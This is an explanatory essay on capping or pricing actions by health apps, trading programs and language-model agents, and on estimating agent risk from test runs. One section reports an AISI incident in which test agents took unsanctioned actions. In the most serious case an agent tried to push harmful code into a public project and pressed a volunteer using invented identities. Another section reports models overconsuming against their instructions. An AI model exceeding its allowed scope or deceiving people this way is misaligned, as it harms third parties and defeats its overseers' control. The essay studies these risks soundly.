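HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk more. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm built for a 90-day trial with people whose blood pressure was slightly high. Each user picks five times of day, about two and a half hours apart. At each one, the algorithm either sends a suggestion suited to the moment or does nothing. Its reward is the logarithm of the user's step count over the next 30 minutes. The app also sends an average of one prompt a day to users who have been sitting still, and the algorithm doesn't control these prompts.

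A prompt may raise the next reward but lower later ones if the user gets tired of prompts. The algorithm keeps track of this risk with a "dosage" variable, updated at each decision time:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent any prompt since the last decision time (otherwise + 0).

A single prompt's contribution to the dosage halves in a little under three days. A user prompted every time would approach a dosage of 20, and one prompted 30% of the time would average about 6.

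Every night, the algorithm estimates how much future reward it loses by sending a suggestion at each dosage level. Because it has so little data, it makes the simplifying assumption that prompts affect the future only through the dosage. The next day, it sends a suggestion with a probability equal to its confidence that the immediate benefit exceeds the loss of future reward. The probability always stays between 10% and 80%, so that the algorithm keeps learning and researchers can analyse the data afterwards.

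HeartSteps sets a limit of five suggestions a day, and its algorithm also estimates the burden of sending each one. Because the probability of sending one is kept within set limits, a user who is always available receives an average of between 0.5 and 4 suggestions a day.

The estimated penalty for sending a prompt mostly reflects fatigue that sets in quickly. In simulations, the best discount factor was 0.9 per decision time, so a loss one week later (35 decision times) has only 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%, of the weight of an immediate one. A user's gradual loss of interest over two months would hardly affect the calculation.

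In those simulations, the algorithm earned more for 29 of 37 users than a standard algorithm that ignored later effects. But the simulations used the same dosage variable as the algorithm to determine how users tired of prompts. The standard algorithm also lacked a safeguard against errors in predicting how much people walk without prompts, so the estimate of fatigue may account for only part of the gain.

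In a pilot with eight people, users took an average of 125 more steps in the half-hour after each decision time than in their first week, when the app sent no suggestions. The pilot had no comparison group, so some of the increase may have come from other parts of the app or from the season. One user walked slightly less than before, and the algorithm kept sending that user suggestions with a probability of 20% to 40% even after the suggestions' estimated benefit fell below zero. Another user walked more at first but began responding less around 10 July, and the algorithm didn't start to cut back until 16 July. Liao and colleagues concluded that they needed a better estimate of the delayed cost, and that an algorithm should send fewer suggestions when it has little evidence that they work.

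### Measuring a cost by withholding actions

The algorithm's starting estimates came from an earlier HeartSteps study of 37 inactive but healthy adults over 42 days. At each of the five daily decision times, the app sent a suggestion with a fixed probability of 30%. The study was a micro-randomised trial, which randomises whether to act at each decision time instead of assigning each person to one treatment for the whole study. Because the prompts were sent at random, the difference in steps between times with and without a prompt measures the prompt's effect. In the later trial, the app also sent activity suggestions with fixed probabilities for a week, according to *Did we personalize?* (2023), which covers 91 of its users.

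A micro-randomised trial can detect small immediate effects because each person provides many observations. Suppose the effect of a prompt is d standard deviations of the step count, and the app sends one with probability p. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs about

N = 7.84/(p(1 − p)d²)

decision times, if the observations are independent. The first HeartSteps study had 37 × 42 × 5 = 7,770 of them, enough to detect an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations.

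Fatigue that builds slowly is much harder to measure. To find out what six weeks of frequent prompts do to someone, a trial has to give some people frequent prompts for six weeks and others infrequent ones, so each person provides only one observation. The table compares the design HeartSteps used, listed first, with two other ways of using the same 37 people.

| What the trial compares | Observations | Smallest effect it would probably detect (standard deviations) |
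|---|---|---|
| One prompt and no prompt | 7,770 decision times | 0.07 |
| A week of many prompts and a week of few | 222 person-weeks | 0.38 |
| Six weeks of many prompts and six weeks of few | 37 people | 0.92 |

The comparison is a little unfair because a person's average over weeks varies less than a measurement from a single half-hour. But even if the average's standard deviation were half that of the half-hour measurement, the last design would still need an effect more than six times as large as the first design would.

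The first HeartSteps study found signs of fatigue. Suggestions had less effect when users had recently received more prompts, and their effect also fell as the study went on. The fall over time is hard to interpret because every user got prompts at the same average rate. Users may have tired of the prompts, or the novelty of the app may have worn off.

The dosage varied too little to show what heavy prompting would do. With a 30% chance at each of 35 decision times, a user gets an average of 10.5 suggestions a week, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The later algorithm could send an average of as many as 28 a week, more than six standard deviations above the study's average. The study therefore had practically no weeks as heavy as those in which fatigue would matter most, so the algorithm had to extrapolate.

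*Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) studies the same difficulty in recommender systems. In its model, a system can recommend "chocolate", which engages users now but makes them less satisfied later, or "kale", which does the reverse. A policy's effect on satisfaction can build up over 10,000 to 100,000 steps, but a single recommendation changes satisfaction so little that noise hides the difference between chocolate and kale.

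Mladenov and colleagues suggest making the system repeat its choice for a while, so that the consequences add up to something it can detect. If one recommendation lowers later engagement by 0.01, fifty in a row lower it by about 0.5. Penalising the system for changing its choice has a similar effect but leaves it more flexible. They prove that repeating choices loses little if satisfaction changes slowly. A health app could likewise randomise whole weeks, as in the second row of the table, although it would then send some prompts at bad moments.

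Asking users how they feel would measure fatigue more directly, but each question is another interruption. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) simulates this problem with 42 artificial users built from HeartSteps data. An algorithm that always asked performed best when questions did no harm, but if they did even slight harm, it was better never to ask. In that case, an algorithm that learned when to ask did worse overall but later gained reward faster than the one that never asked.

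### Oralytics

The Oralytics app sends messages encouraging people to brush their teeth well, using data from a toothbrush with sensors. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes plans for its first trial, with about 72 people over 70 days. The algorithm decides twice a day, an hour before each usual brushing time, whether to send a message.

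With so little data, Trella and colleagues didn't expect the algorithm to be able to learn the later effects of its messages. They chose a simpler kind that considers only the immediate reward, and put the later effects into the reward by hand:

reward = seconds of good brushing − cost of the message.

Good brushing time excludes time spent pressing too hard and is capped at 180 seconds per session. The penalty for a message depends on the share of decision times over about the past week at which the user got one. A message carries a penalty of 100 if that share is above 80%. If the user brushes well, averaging more than 111 seconds, a separate penalty of 100 applies when the share is above 50%. A good brusher's next message therefore carries no penalty at a share of 40%, a penalty of 100 at 60% and a penalty of 200 at 90%.

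This is formally an action price, but it works much like a budget. In the two earlier data sets, people brushed for an average of 86 and 78 seconds per session, including skipped sessions. A charge of 100 exceeds both averages, so few messages would be worth sending once it applied.

The researchers set the thresholds by judgement, then used simulations to help choose the two charges. The simulated users were based on 13 people who had never received a message, so the researchers had to assume how well messages work and how quickly people tire of them. When a simulated user's recent messages passed the thresholds, later ones had 80%, 50% or 0% of their original effect. The effect recovered after a week if the algorithm had cut back enough.

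Results were worst in every version when there was no penalty for sending prompts. The best penalties were higher when fatigue was stronger, and when fatigue was mild, the best extra penalty for good brushers was zero. Trella and colleagues set both penalties to 100 as a compromise between these cases, and between the average user and those who brushed least.

This agrees with the square-root rule, under which a rough figure for the cost did far better than none. But the simulated users began to tire at exactly the thresholds where the charges began, so the simulations show that the charges help if the thresholds are right, but not where real people start to tire. If real people began to tire when they got messages 30% of the time, the charges would start too late. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes a later clinical trial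 of Oralytics, which still aimed to avoid burdening users by sending prompts only when they were likely to work.

### Three charges on trading orders

On a stock exchange, traders send offers to buy or sell at stated prices, and the exchange keeps a list of those that nobody has accepted yet. The gap between the best buying and selling prices is the spread, and the amount on offer is the depth. A narrow spread and large depth make trading cheaper for everybody else. Programs called high-frequency traders place, change and cancel offers very quickly, and most of these messages never lead to a trade. Some are market makers, which earn the spread by offering both to buy and to sell, and they have to update their offers whenever prices move.

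In 2012, exchanges in Oslo and Milan began charging traders based on their order-to-trade ratio, the number of orders sent for each trade made. Canada's market regulator, which had based its fees on the number of trades, began counting messages as well that year. Flanagan (2012), in *Canadian Regulation Fees Spark Debate*, reports that the regulator wanted its fees to reflect what drove its costs.

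| | Oslo | Milan | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free allowance | 70 messages per trade, over a month | 100 orders per trade, over a day | None |
| Charge | 0.05 kroner per message above the allowance | €0.01 to €0.025 per order above the allowance, at most €1,000 a day per firm | A fee based on messages and trades |
| Type of limit | Mixture | Mixture | Price |
| Traffic | Small or no overall fall in the ratio | Ratio fell from 30–200 to 10 or less | Trades, quotes and cancellations fell 30% |
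| Spreads | No significant change | No significant change | Rose 9% |

The rules in Oslo and Milan resemble Roberts and Spence's licences for pollution, because traders pay only for what exceeds an allowance. But the allowance grows with each trade, so in Oslo a program already above its allowance saves up to 70 × 0.05 = 3.50 kroner in charges by making one more trade. It could therefore gain from tiny trades that it has no other reason to make. The exchange anticipated this and doesn't count trades worth less than 500 kroner.

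Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, found that Oslo's fee did no significant harm to spreads, depth or price stability. They compared shares that had attracted many orders per trade with shares that had attracted few, before and after the fee began. They also found no sign that trading conditions had worsened in Oslo relative to other exchanges trading the same shares.

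It is less clear whether the fee changed much. The average ratio fell from 24.4 in autumn 2011 to 17.3 in spring 2012, mostly before the exchange announced the fee, and was 16.7 in the autumn after it began. In the 64 cases where a firm's ratio in one share was above 50 in May, it had fallen by 36% on average by September. Jørgensen and colleagues take this as evidence that traders responded. But unusually high ratios tend to fall anyway, and in the other cases the ratio rose by 54% on average. Their comparison of the two groups of shares also suggested a fall in traffic, but the fall was not statistically significant.

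The estimate for depth is also imprecise. In the version with the most controls, depth fell by 48,000 kroner relative to the shares with few orders, with a standard error of 51,000. Average depth had been 267,000 kroner that spring, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about half to a rise of about a fifth.

*Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) compared 51 Italian shares traded in Milan with 51 similar ones from other eurozone countries, two months before and after the charge began. Depth fell by about 20% at the best prices and by about 30% across the five best prices. Trades moved prices about 45% more, and turnover fell by about 10%. Trading on other exchanges didn't make up for the loss. However, anything else that affected only the Italian shares in those months could have contributed.

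A later paper, *Curbing the growth of stock trading?*, disputes the result. It covers Milan from 2011 to 2013 and finds that the charge had no meaningful effect on how easily people could trade or how much prices fluctuated. Jørgensen and colleagues say that Friederich and Payne found a 15% rise in Milan's spreads, but Friederich and Payne's published study reports no significant change.

*Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) found that the fee in Canada made trading at the best available price more expensive for institutions but not for small investors. According to Jørgensen and colleagues, a 2016 version of the paper found that small investors' costs rose too, because market makers had reduced their activity.

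### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that the rules treated useful orders differently. Milan counted every order. Oslo doesn't count an order that stays unchanged for more than a second, or a change that improves the price or the amount on offer. A market maker that moves both its offers when prices shift usually improves one of them, so only about half of its changes can count. Jørgensen and colleagues think these exemptions explain why Oslo's market stayed healthy.

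In theory, the price of an action should equal the harm it does, but some orders also help other traders. Suppose updating an offer costs the exchange 0.01, earns the market maker 0.005 and saves other traders 0.03. If the exchange charges 0.01 for the update, the market maker stops making it, and the net loss to everyone is 0.025. So a charge that exactly covers the exchange's costs can be too high. Oslo's exemptions partly correct for this because they depend on what an order does as well as on the number of orders.

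Uncertainty about the charge may also matter. According to Jørgensen and colleagues, Canadian traders didn't know at first how the regulator would calculate their bill at the end of the month. A market maker in that position may widen its spread in case the bill is large.

Milan's traders cut their ratios of orders to trades sharply, far more than the charge itself would suggest. A firm that made 100 trades and sent 60,000 orders in a day would owe €600. At ten times that activity it would owe only €1,000 because of the daily cap, and further orders that day would be free. Only seven of roughly 90 firms had averaged more than 100 orders per trade, and Friederich and Payne suspect that these few feared tougher rules if they didn't cut back. If so, the charge worked as an unwritten budget. Under Weitzman's formula, a price is risky in this situation because nobody can predict how far a given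 charge will reduce activity.

A limit that applies over a longer period, such as Oslo's monthly rule, leaves more room for busy days but gives less protection against bursts of orders, which could slow down the exchange's computers. Suppose a market maker makes 100 trades a day and sends 150 orders per trade on a busy day and 50 on a quiet one. With an allowance of 100 orders per trade, it owes €50 for the busy day in Milan, but it would owe nothing if the exchange averaged the two days.

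Three markets with one rule each are too few to tell which of these explanations is right, especially since Oslo's fee may have had little effect on traffic. The Oslo and Milan studies measured the charges' side effects on trading but didn't estimate how much the exchanges and other traders saved on computing, so they can't show whether either charge was worthwhile.

### What carries over to general agents

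The company could measure some of its database agent's unmeasured harm by cancelling 30% of the agent's passes at random and comparing the complaints that follow cancelled and completed passes. This would work for harm that is frequent and appears quickly. Unlike a cancelled prompt, which disappears, a cancelled pass leaves its duplicates for the next pass to merge. That pass then does more work and may do more harm, so the company would have to compare longer periods, which gives it fewer observations.

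Randomly withholding actions can't rule out rare disasters. The first HeartSteps study sent about 2,300 suggestions. If an agent made that many passes without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the risk per pass would still be about 0.13%. At that rate, a disaster in the next 1,000 passes would be more likely than not. Health prompts and trading orders are easier to study because each one does little harm and researchers can average over thousands of them.

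Exemptions like Oslo's are also harder to write for a general agent. A trading program can only place, change or cancel an order, and the exchange can see within a second whether the order stayed in place. The database agent can run any script, and staff may not find out for months whether a merge was useful. If a limit exempted merges that looked useful at the time, most of the agent's damage could come from exempt merges. HeartSteps and Oralytics have even fewer choices than a trading program. They only decide whether to send a message, so they can't get round a limit by putting ten prompts into one.

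AI agents may not respond to a charge as traders did, either. In Oslo and Milan, people who understood the new rules could reprogram their trading systems, and in Milan they may also have worried about what the regulator would do next. An AI agent that only reads that each action carries a charge of 4 may not change its behaviour unless it has been trained to take such charges into account.

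## How do language-model agents act with and without limits?

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes what to do next, such as a web search, and a program carries it out. The model then reads the result and chooses again. A company can put a price on the agent's actions by stating it in the agent's instructions. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested whether agents then behave differently.

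### Telling an agent that acting is costly

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave 1,000 factual questions to Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The model could answer each question from memory or look for information first. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 if it came from memory, but only between 0.1 and 0.65 if it came after a lookup. The model's instructions included this lower reward, which varied from question to question.

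The model answered 22.6% of questions correctly from memory and 57.8% when it always looked things up. For an average question, a lookup was therefore worthwhile only if 0.578γ exceeded 0.226, or γ was above 0.39.

| How the model decided | Questions looked up | Correct answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never look up | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always look up | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Own choice, without reasoning first | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
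| Own choice, with reasoning first | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| The same, with calibrated probabilities | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

When the model did not write out any reasoning, it searched for nearly everything, regardless of the search penalty γ. With written reasoning it searched much less often, but its choices still depended only weakly on γ. The reasoning sometimes mentioned the penalty, but the model then decided on other grounds. It mostly answered if its reasoning produced a plausible answer and searched if it did not.

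Deciding whether to look something up requires an accurate estimate of how likely the model is to be right without a lookup, and the model was badly overconfident. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 62 percentage points on average. Ding and colleagues used its results on other questions to correct its stated confidence, which cut the gap to 3 points, and put the corrected probability into the prompt. The model then looked things up slightly more often overall, with more lookups when the penalty for each was low and fewer when it was high. Most of the improvement in reward came from letting the model reason, which added 0.039, compared with 0.010 from the corrected probability.

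The calibrated probabilities made a much larger difference in a puzzle with three boxes, one of which holds a prize worth 1. The model can guess at once or open boxes first, but each opening multiplies the eventual prize by γ. When two boxes are left, opening one reveals where the prize is and guarantees γ times its current value, so guessing is better only if the likelier box has a probability above γ. With the probabilities and room to reason, the model followed the best policy in 94% of 100 puzzles. With reasoning but no probabilities it managed 23%, which is expected because nobody could play well without knowing the odds. With probabilities but no reasoning it managed only 20%, even though it had all the information it needed.

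In a third task, the model had to write code to read a data file of unknown format. It could test one feature of the format at a time, or guess the format and run the code. Each test and each run reduced the reward by some factor. If a test kept 80% of the reward, a run kept anything from 89% to 41%. The model always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, even when a run would have reduced the reward less. Reinforcement learning on the reduced reward cut the number of tests from 2.67 to 2.13 per task, but the model still tested first every time. Training therefore lowered the action rate without teaching the model to adjust when the size of the reductions changed. The model began to adjust once the prompt included the probability of each format, which a small separate network had predicted from the file's name.

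Ding and colleagues corrected the model's confidence using questions with known answers. This would be harder to do for the database agent because the company has no list of merges that lost a complaint.

Models show the same weakness on larger tasks. In *SimulCost* (2026), language models choose the settings for physics simulations and are told that every attempt adds to the cost. Experts who read the records found that models sometimes kept looking for the best result after getting an acceptable one early. Models also chose much finer resolution than the task required, which raises the cost of each attempt but not the number of attempts.

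### Showing an agent its remaining budget

An agent with a budget needs to know how much of it is left, but doesn't need a probability to compare with a price. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with agents that answer questions by searching the web and opening pages. After every step, one version saw how many searches and page visits it had left, along with brief advice on how to use them. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

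| Cap on each tool | Agent sees what is left | Searches used | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ |
| 10 | Yes | 8.5 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ |
| 30 | No | 13.8 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | No | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ |

With the same cap of 10, the agent that could see its budget used slightly more searches and opened almost twice as many pages as the one that could not. Seeing the budget helped the agent use it better. With a cap of 100, the gain from seeing the budget was between 1 and 2.6 percentage points for three models on three sets of questions, though some of these gains were no larger than the variation between runs.

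Raising the cap tenfold less than doubled the number of searches. Agents that could not see their budget often stopped with most of it unused because they concluded that they had an answer or were stuck. The earlier database agent, whose objective included no penalty for passes, made as many as its computer allowed. A language model acting on instructions does not use every available action so consistently. Depending on the task, it may stop too soon, as it did here, or continue after a good result, as it did in the simulations.

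### What a cap does to success

A step cap hurts performance most on tasks that need many steps. *Odysseys* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on web tasks that require work across many pages. The model completed 44.5% of the tasks perfectly within 100 steps, 59.5% within 150 and 76.5% within 200. Even with 200 steps, it hit the cap in 14.5% of runs.

Raising the step limit from 180 to 200 increased the success rate by 9.5 points, compared with 6 points for raising it from 100 to 120. In the square-root formula, each further pass was worth less than the one before, but an unfinished web task counts as a failure however close the agent came. Stopping an agent just before it finishes therefore keeps all the downsides of acting but loses the benefit. Even with the longer limit, the agent still sometimes collected all the information but never wrote the summary or spreadsheet the user had asked for.

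On short tasks, the same step cap can barely affect one agent and severely limit another. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests how agents handle conflicts with one another while using computers. Its human reference solutions took about ten steps on average and never more than 18. Claude Opus 5 hit a 20-step cap in only 0.5% of rounds, and doubling the cap raised its success rate by 1.8 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash hit the same cap in 89.2% of rounds. Doubling the cap raised its success rate from 3% to 13%, but it spent many of the extra steps rereading files and repeating commands, and it still reached the higher cap in 44.1% of rounds. An agent that keeps hitting its cap may be repeating actions without making progress.

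*SceneActBench* (2026), a test of agents that work on three-dimensional scenes, scored the same runs at several points between 10 and 150 steps. The additional steps raised overall scores by 12.0 to 27.7 points, depending on the agent. Scores on camera-positioning tasks rose by 51.3 points on average, while the change on tasks with jointed objects ranged from a loss of 3.0 to a gain of 6.1. The ranking of the agents also changed with the number of steps, so a company might choose a different agent if it compared them at 10 steps rather than 150.

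More often, performance improves as agents take more actions and then levels off. Agents did better on the research tasks in *EpiBench* (2026) with 10 tool calls than with 5, but hardly better with 15, because the remaining failures came from misusing evidence the agents already had. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) gave coding agents between 25 and 200 steps. Agents without a prescribed way of working explored more when given extra steps, but their repairs were no better. In one set-up, they used about 2.3 times as much text at 200 steps as at 25 without fixing more problems. Agents instructed to reproduce a fault, trace it and then repair it needed more steps before the instructions helped, and under a tight limit they could do worse than agents with simpler instructions.

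The evidence that extra steps do harm is weaker. In *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026), agents that put objects in their places succeeded 51.5% of the time with 30 steps, 60.0% with 50 and 59.4% with 100. The 0.6-point drop between 50 and 100 steps could easily be chance. In *ESI-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 explored simulated spaces to answer questions about them, and its accuracy barely changed after 30 steps and fell slightly after 40. The proposed explanations for harm are plausible: an early mistake has longer to cause trouble, and an agent that already has the answer may confuse itself by looking further.

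All these curves measure whether the agent finished its task. A company can use them to see what it gives up by setting a cap, which is the neglect cost, but they don't record what else the agent disturbed. Where the curve is flat, the company hardly needs that information: if steps 31 to 50 add nothing to success, even a tiny unmeasured harm per step is a reason to stop at 30.

### Actions that nobody asked for

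In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that some of its test agents had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

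| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The overall figure of 8.2% of runs is an average over very different models, and it counts events that weren't independent. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

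AISI deliberately made the test permissive. The agents had open access to the internet, the developers' misuse filters were off, and the instructions didn't forbid deceiving people. A mistake in some of the prompts also led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models to overstep, but some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

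Ordinary use involves a different mix of situations from the test. Suppose one ordinary task in 10,000 resembles the test, and agents overstep in 8.2% of those. That would produce about 8 incidents per million tasks. If agents also overstepped in one in 10,000 of the other tasks, that would add about 100 incidents per million, but the test doesn't measure that rate. It could be far lower, or it could be higher for some jobs, such as those that give an agent access to a company's payments and email for weeks. AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing and said it couldn't yet tell how likely it was elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported their own incidents, which AISI took as a sign that agents inside research settings can do harm without anybody misusing them.

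A rate per run can't be turned into a rate per action, since one run may include hundreds of actions. If agents overstep mainly after the intended routes have failed, most of the risk comes late in a run, and stopping early would cut the risk by a larger share than it cuts the number of actions. The most serious attempt took many connected steps, so a cap on actions could have cut it short. But solving the challenge properly also takes many steps, and AISI's own remedies are narrower internet access and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

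### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Earlier sections assumed that every action carries the same risk when calculating how risk accumulates. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a similar rule for whole tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR times skilled people on each task and reports an agent's 50% horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

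Ord's model has a constant hazard rate, which means that an agent that has not yet failed is always equally likely to fail in the next minute's worth of work. One reason to expect this is that a task consists of many steps, any of which can end the attempt. An agent with horizon h then completes a task of length t with probability

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

so the horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. The model predicts that the horizon for 80% success is about a third of the horizon for 50%.

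Less than a year later, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that he had probably been wrong. A new analysis had fitted a more general curve, the Weibull, in which

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the version with constant hazard and the version with k below 1 give different predictions for tasks much shorter or longer than an hour.

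| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Longest task with 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% |

The 99% figures matter most for unattended work, but they are the least certain. METR's usual curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull, or slightly better, but Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull's.

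Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves can't show a falling hazard. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 minutes. The hazard is constant within each task, but the average success rate makes it appear to fall. Lengthening tasks from 0 to 10 minutes cuts the average by 28%, while lengthening them from 100 to 110 minutes cuts it by only 7%, because nearly all the successes at that length are on easy tasks.

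Running each task twice can distinguish between the two explanations, under some assumptions. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two 10-minute runs both succeed should equal the chance that one 20-minute run succeeds, which is 56% in the example. If the hazard falls during a task, the single task with the same chance of success is more than twice as long, and if the hazard rises, it is less than twice as long. In Zhao's model, it is 2^(1/k) times as long.

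In METR's data, the typical factor for the best models was about 1.3 in an older release and 1.4 in a newer one, which points to a rising hazard. No model in either release showed a clearly falling hazard. For all five leading models in the older release, the 95% interval excluded a constant hazard even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, which are less likely to fail together because of a shared fault. Results from the newer release were less consistent. On tasks that METR had timed people doing, rather than estimating the time, none of ten leading models showed a clearly rising hazard.

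Zhao's result depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, including that long tasks are as varied in difficulty as short ones. It also depends on treating a one-hour task as the first hour of a longer task. If longer tasks are harder per minute, the same pattern appears even if nothing gets worse during a run. Settling this would require testing agents on the same task cut off at several lengths.

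Whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant during a job affects whether a company should split up long jobs. Suppose an agent completes an hour-long job half the time, and a fresh start after 30 minutes resets the hazard. If the hazard is constant, the chance that both halves succeed is still 50%. It is 71% if the hazard rises with k = 2, and 40% if it falls with k = 0.6. Existing evidence is weak evidence against k = 0.6 and doesn't distinguish between the other two.

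### Drifting into maximising

An agent can also fail by continuing something it should have stopped. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on simple balancing tasks. Each task ran for 100 steps, with ten trials for each model. In one task, the model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. Consuming a resource raised the quantity, so when it was too high, the right choice was to do nothing until it came down. Both models mostly succeeded.

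When balancing two such quantities, both models sometimes kept raising one far beyond its target of 100, even though the instructions and feedback showed throughout that this was wrong. In one trial, GPT-4o mini did well for 41 steps, then began to overconsume and ended 227 above the target. In another, it kept increasing the amount it consumed per step, up to 325, and ended 10,978 above the target.

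A different task rewarded the models for collecting two goods evenly, because each extra unit of the same good was worth less than the last. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku collected both goods fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 on it took only one. An explicit hint about balance reduced such failures but did not eliminate them.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose published selected examples without overall failure rates, so their results show that this drift can happen but not how often. Both models are also old and small by the standards of late 2026. One explanation they suggest is that a model starts to copy its own recent actions, which fill more and more of the text it reads. If so, showing the agent only the current state might help, since these tasks didn't require memory of earlier steps.

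In three of the published trials with two targets, the overconsumption began at steps 8, 42 and 67. A limit of 40 steps would have prevented it in the two later cases, although a 40-step test would not have revealed the problem in those trials. In the worst trial, about nine-tenths of the excess built up after step 47, as the model took larger and larger amounts, so a limit on the size of each action would also have reduced it.

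### What clean runs can show

Suppose a company tests its agent n times and sees no harm. If the true risk of harm is p per run and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest risk that a clean record leaves open at the usual 95% level is the one that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small risks, p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 0.3% per run. An agent with that risk would pass all 1,000 runs one time in 20. If the company used that agent 1,000 times a week, it could expect three harmful runs a week.

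The true risk may be much lower, even zero, but the company would need three million clean runs to bring the bound down to one in a million. Showing that an agent will cause at most one accident a year on average takes three times as many clean test runs as the agent will make in that year. The 44 clean runs by five models in AISI's test only limit the models' average risk to about 7% under the conditions of that test.

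If the risk depends mainly on the task, repeating a task adds less evidence than testing a new one. A company might do a thousand runs by repeating each of ten tasks 100 times. If some kinds of task reliably lead to harm and the rest never do, the company has tested only ten cases, and harmful tasks could still make up a quarter of all tasks. Runs of 40 steps also don't show what happens at step 67.

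The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every harmful run. If they catch only a fraction d of them, the bound rises to 3/(dn). For example, if reviewers catch only one in ten of the runs in which a database agent loses complaints, 1,000 runs with no detected harm are still consistent with a risk of up to 3% per run.
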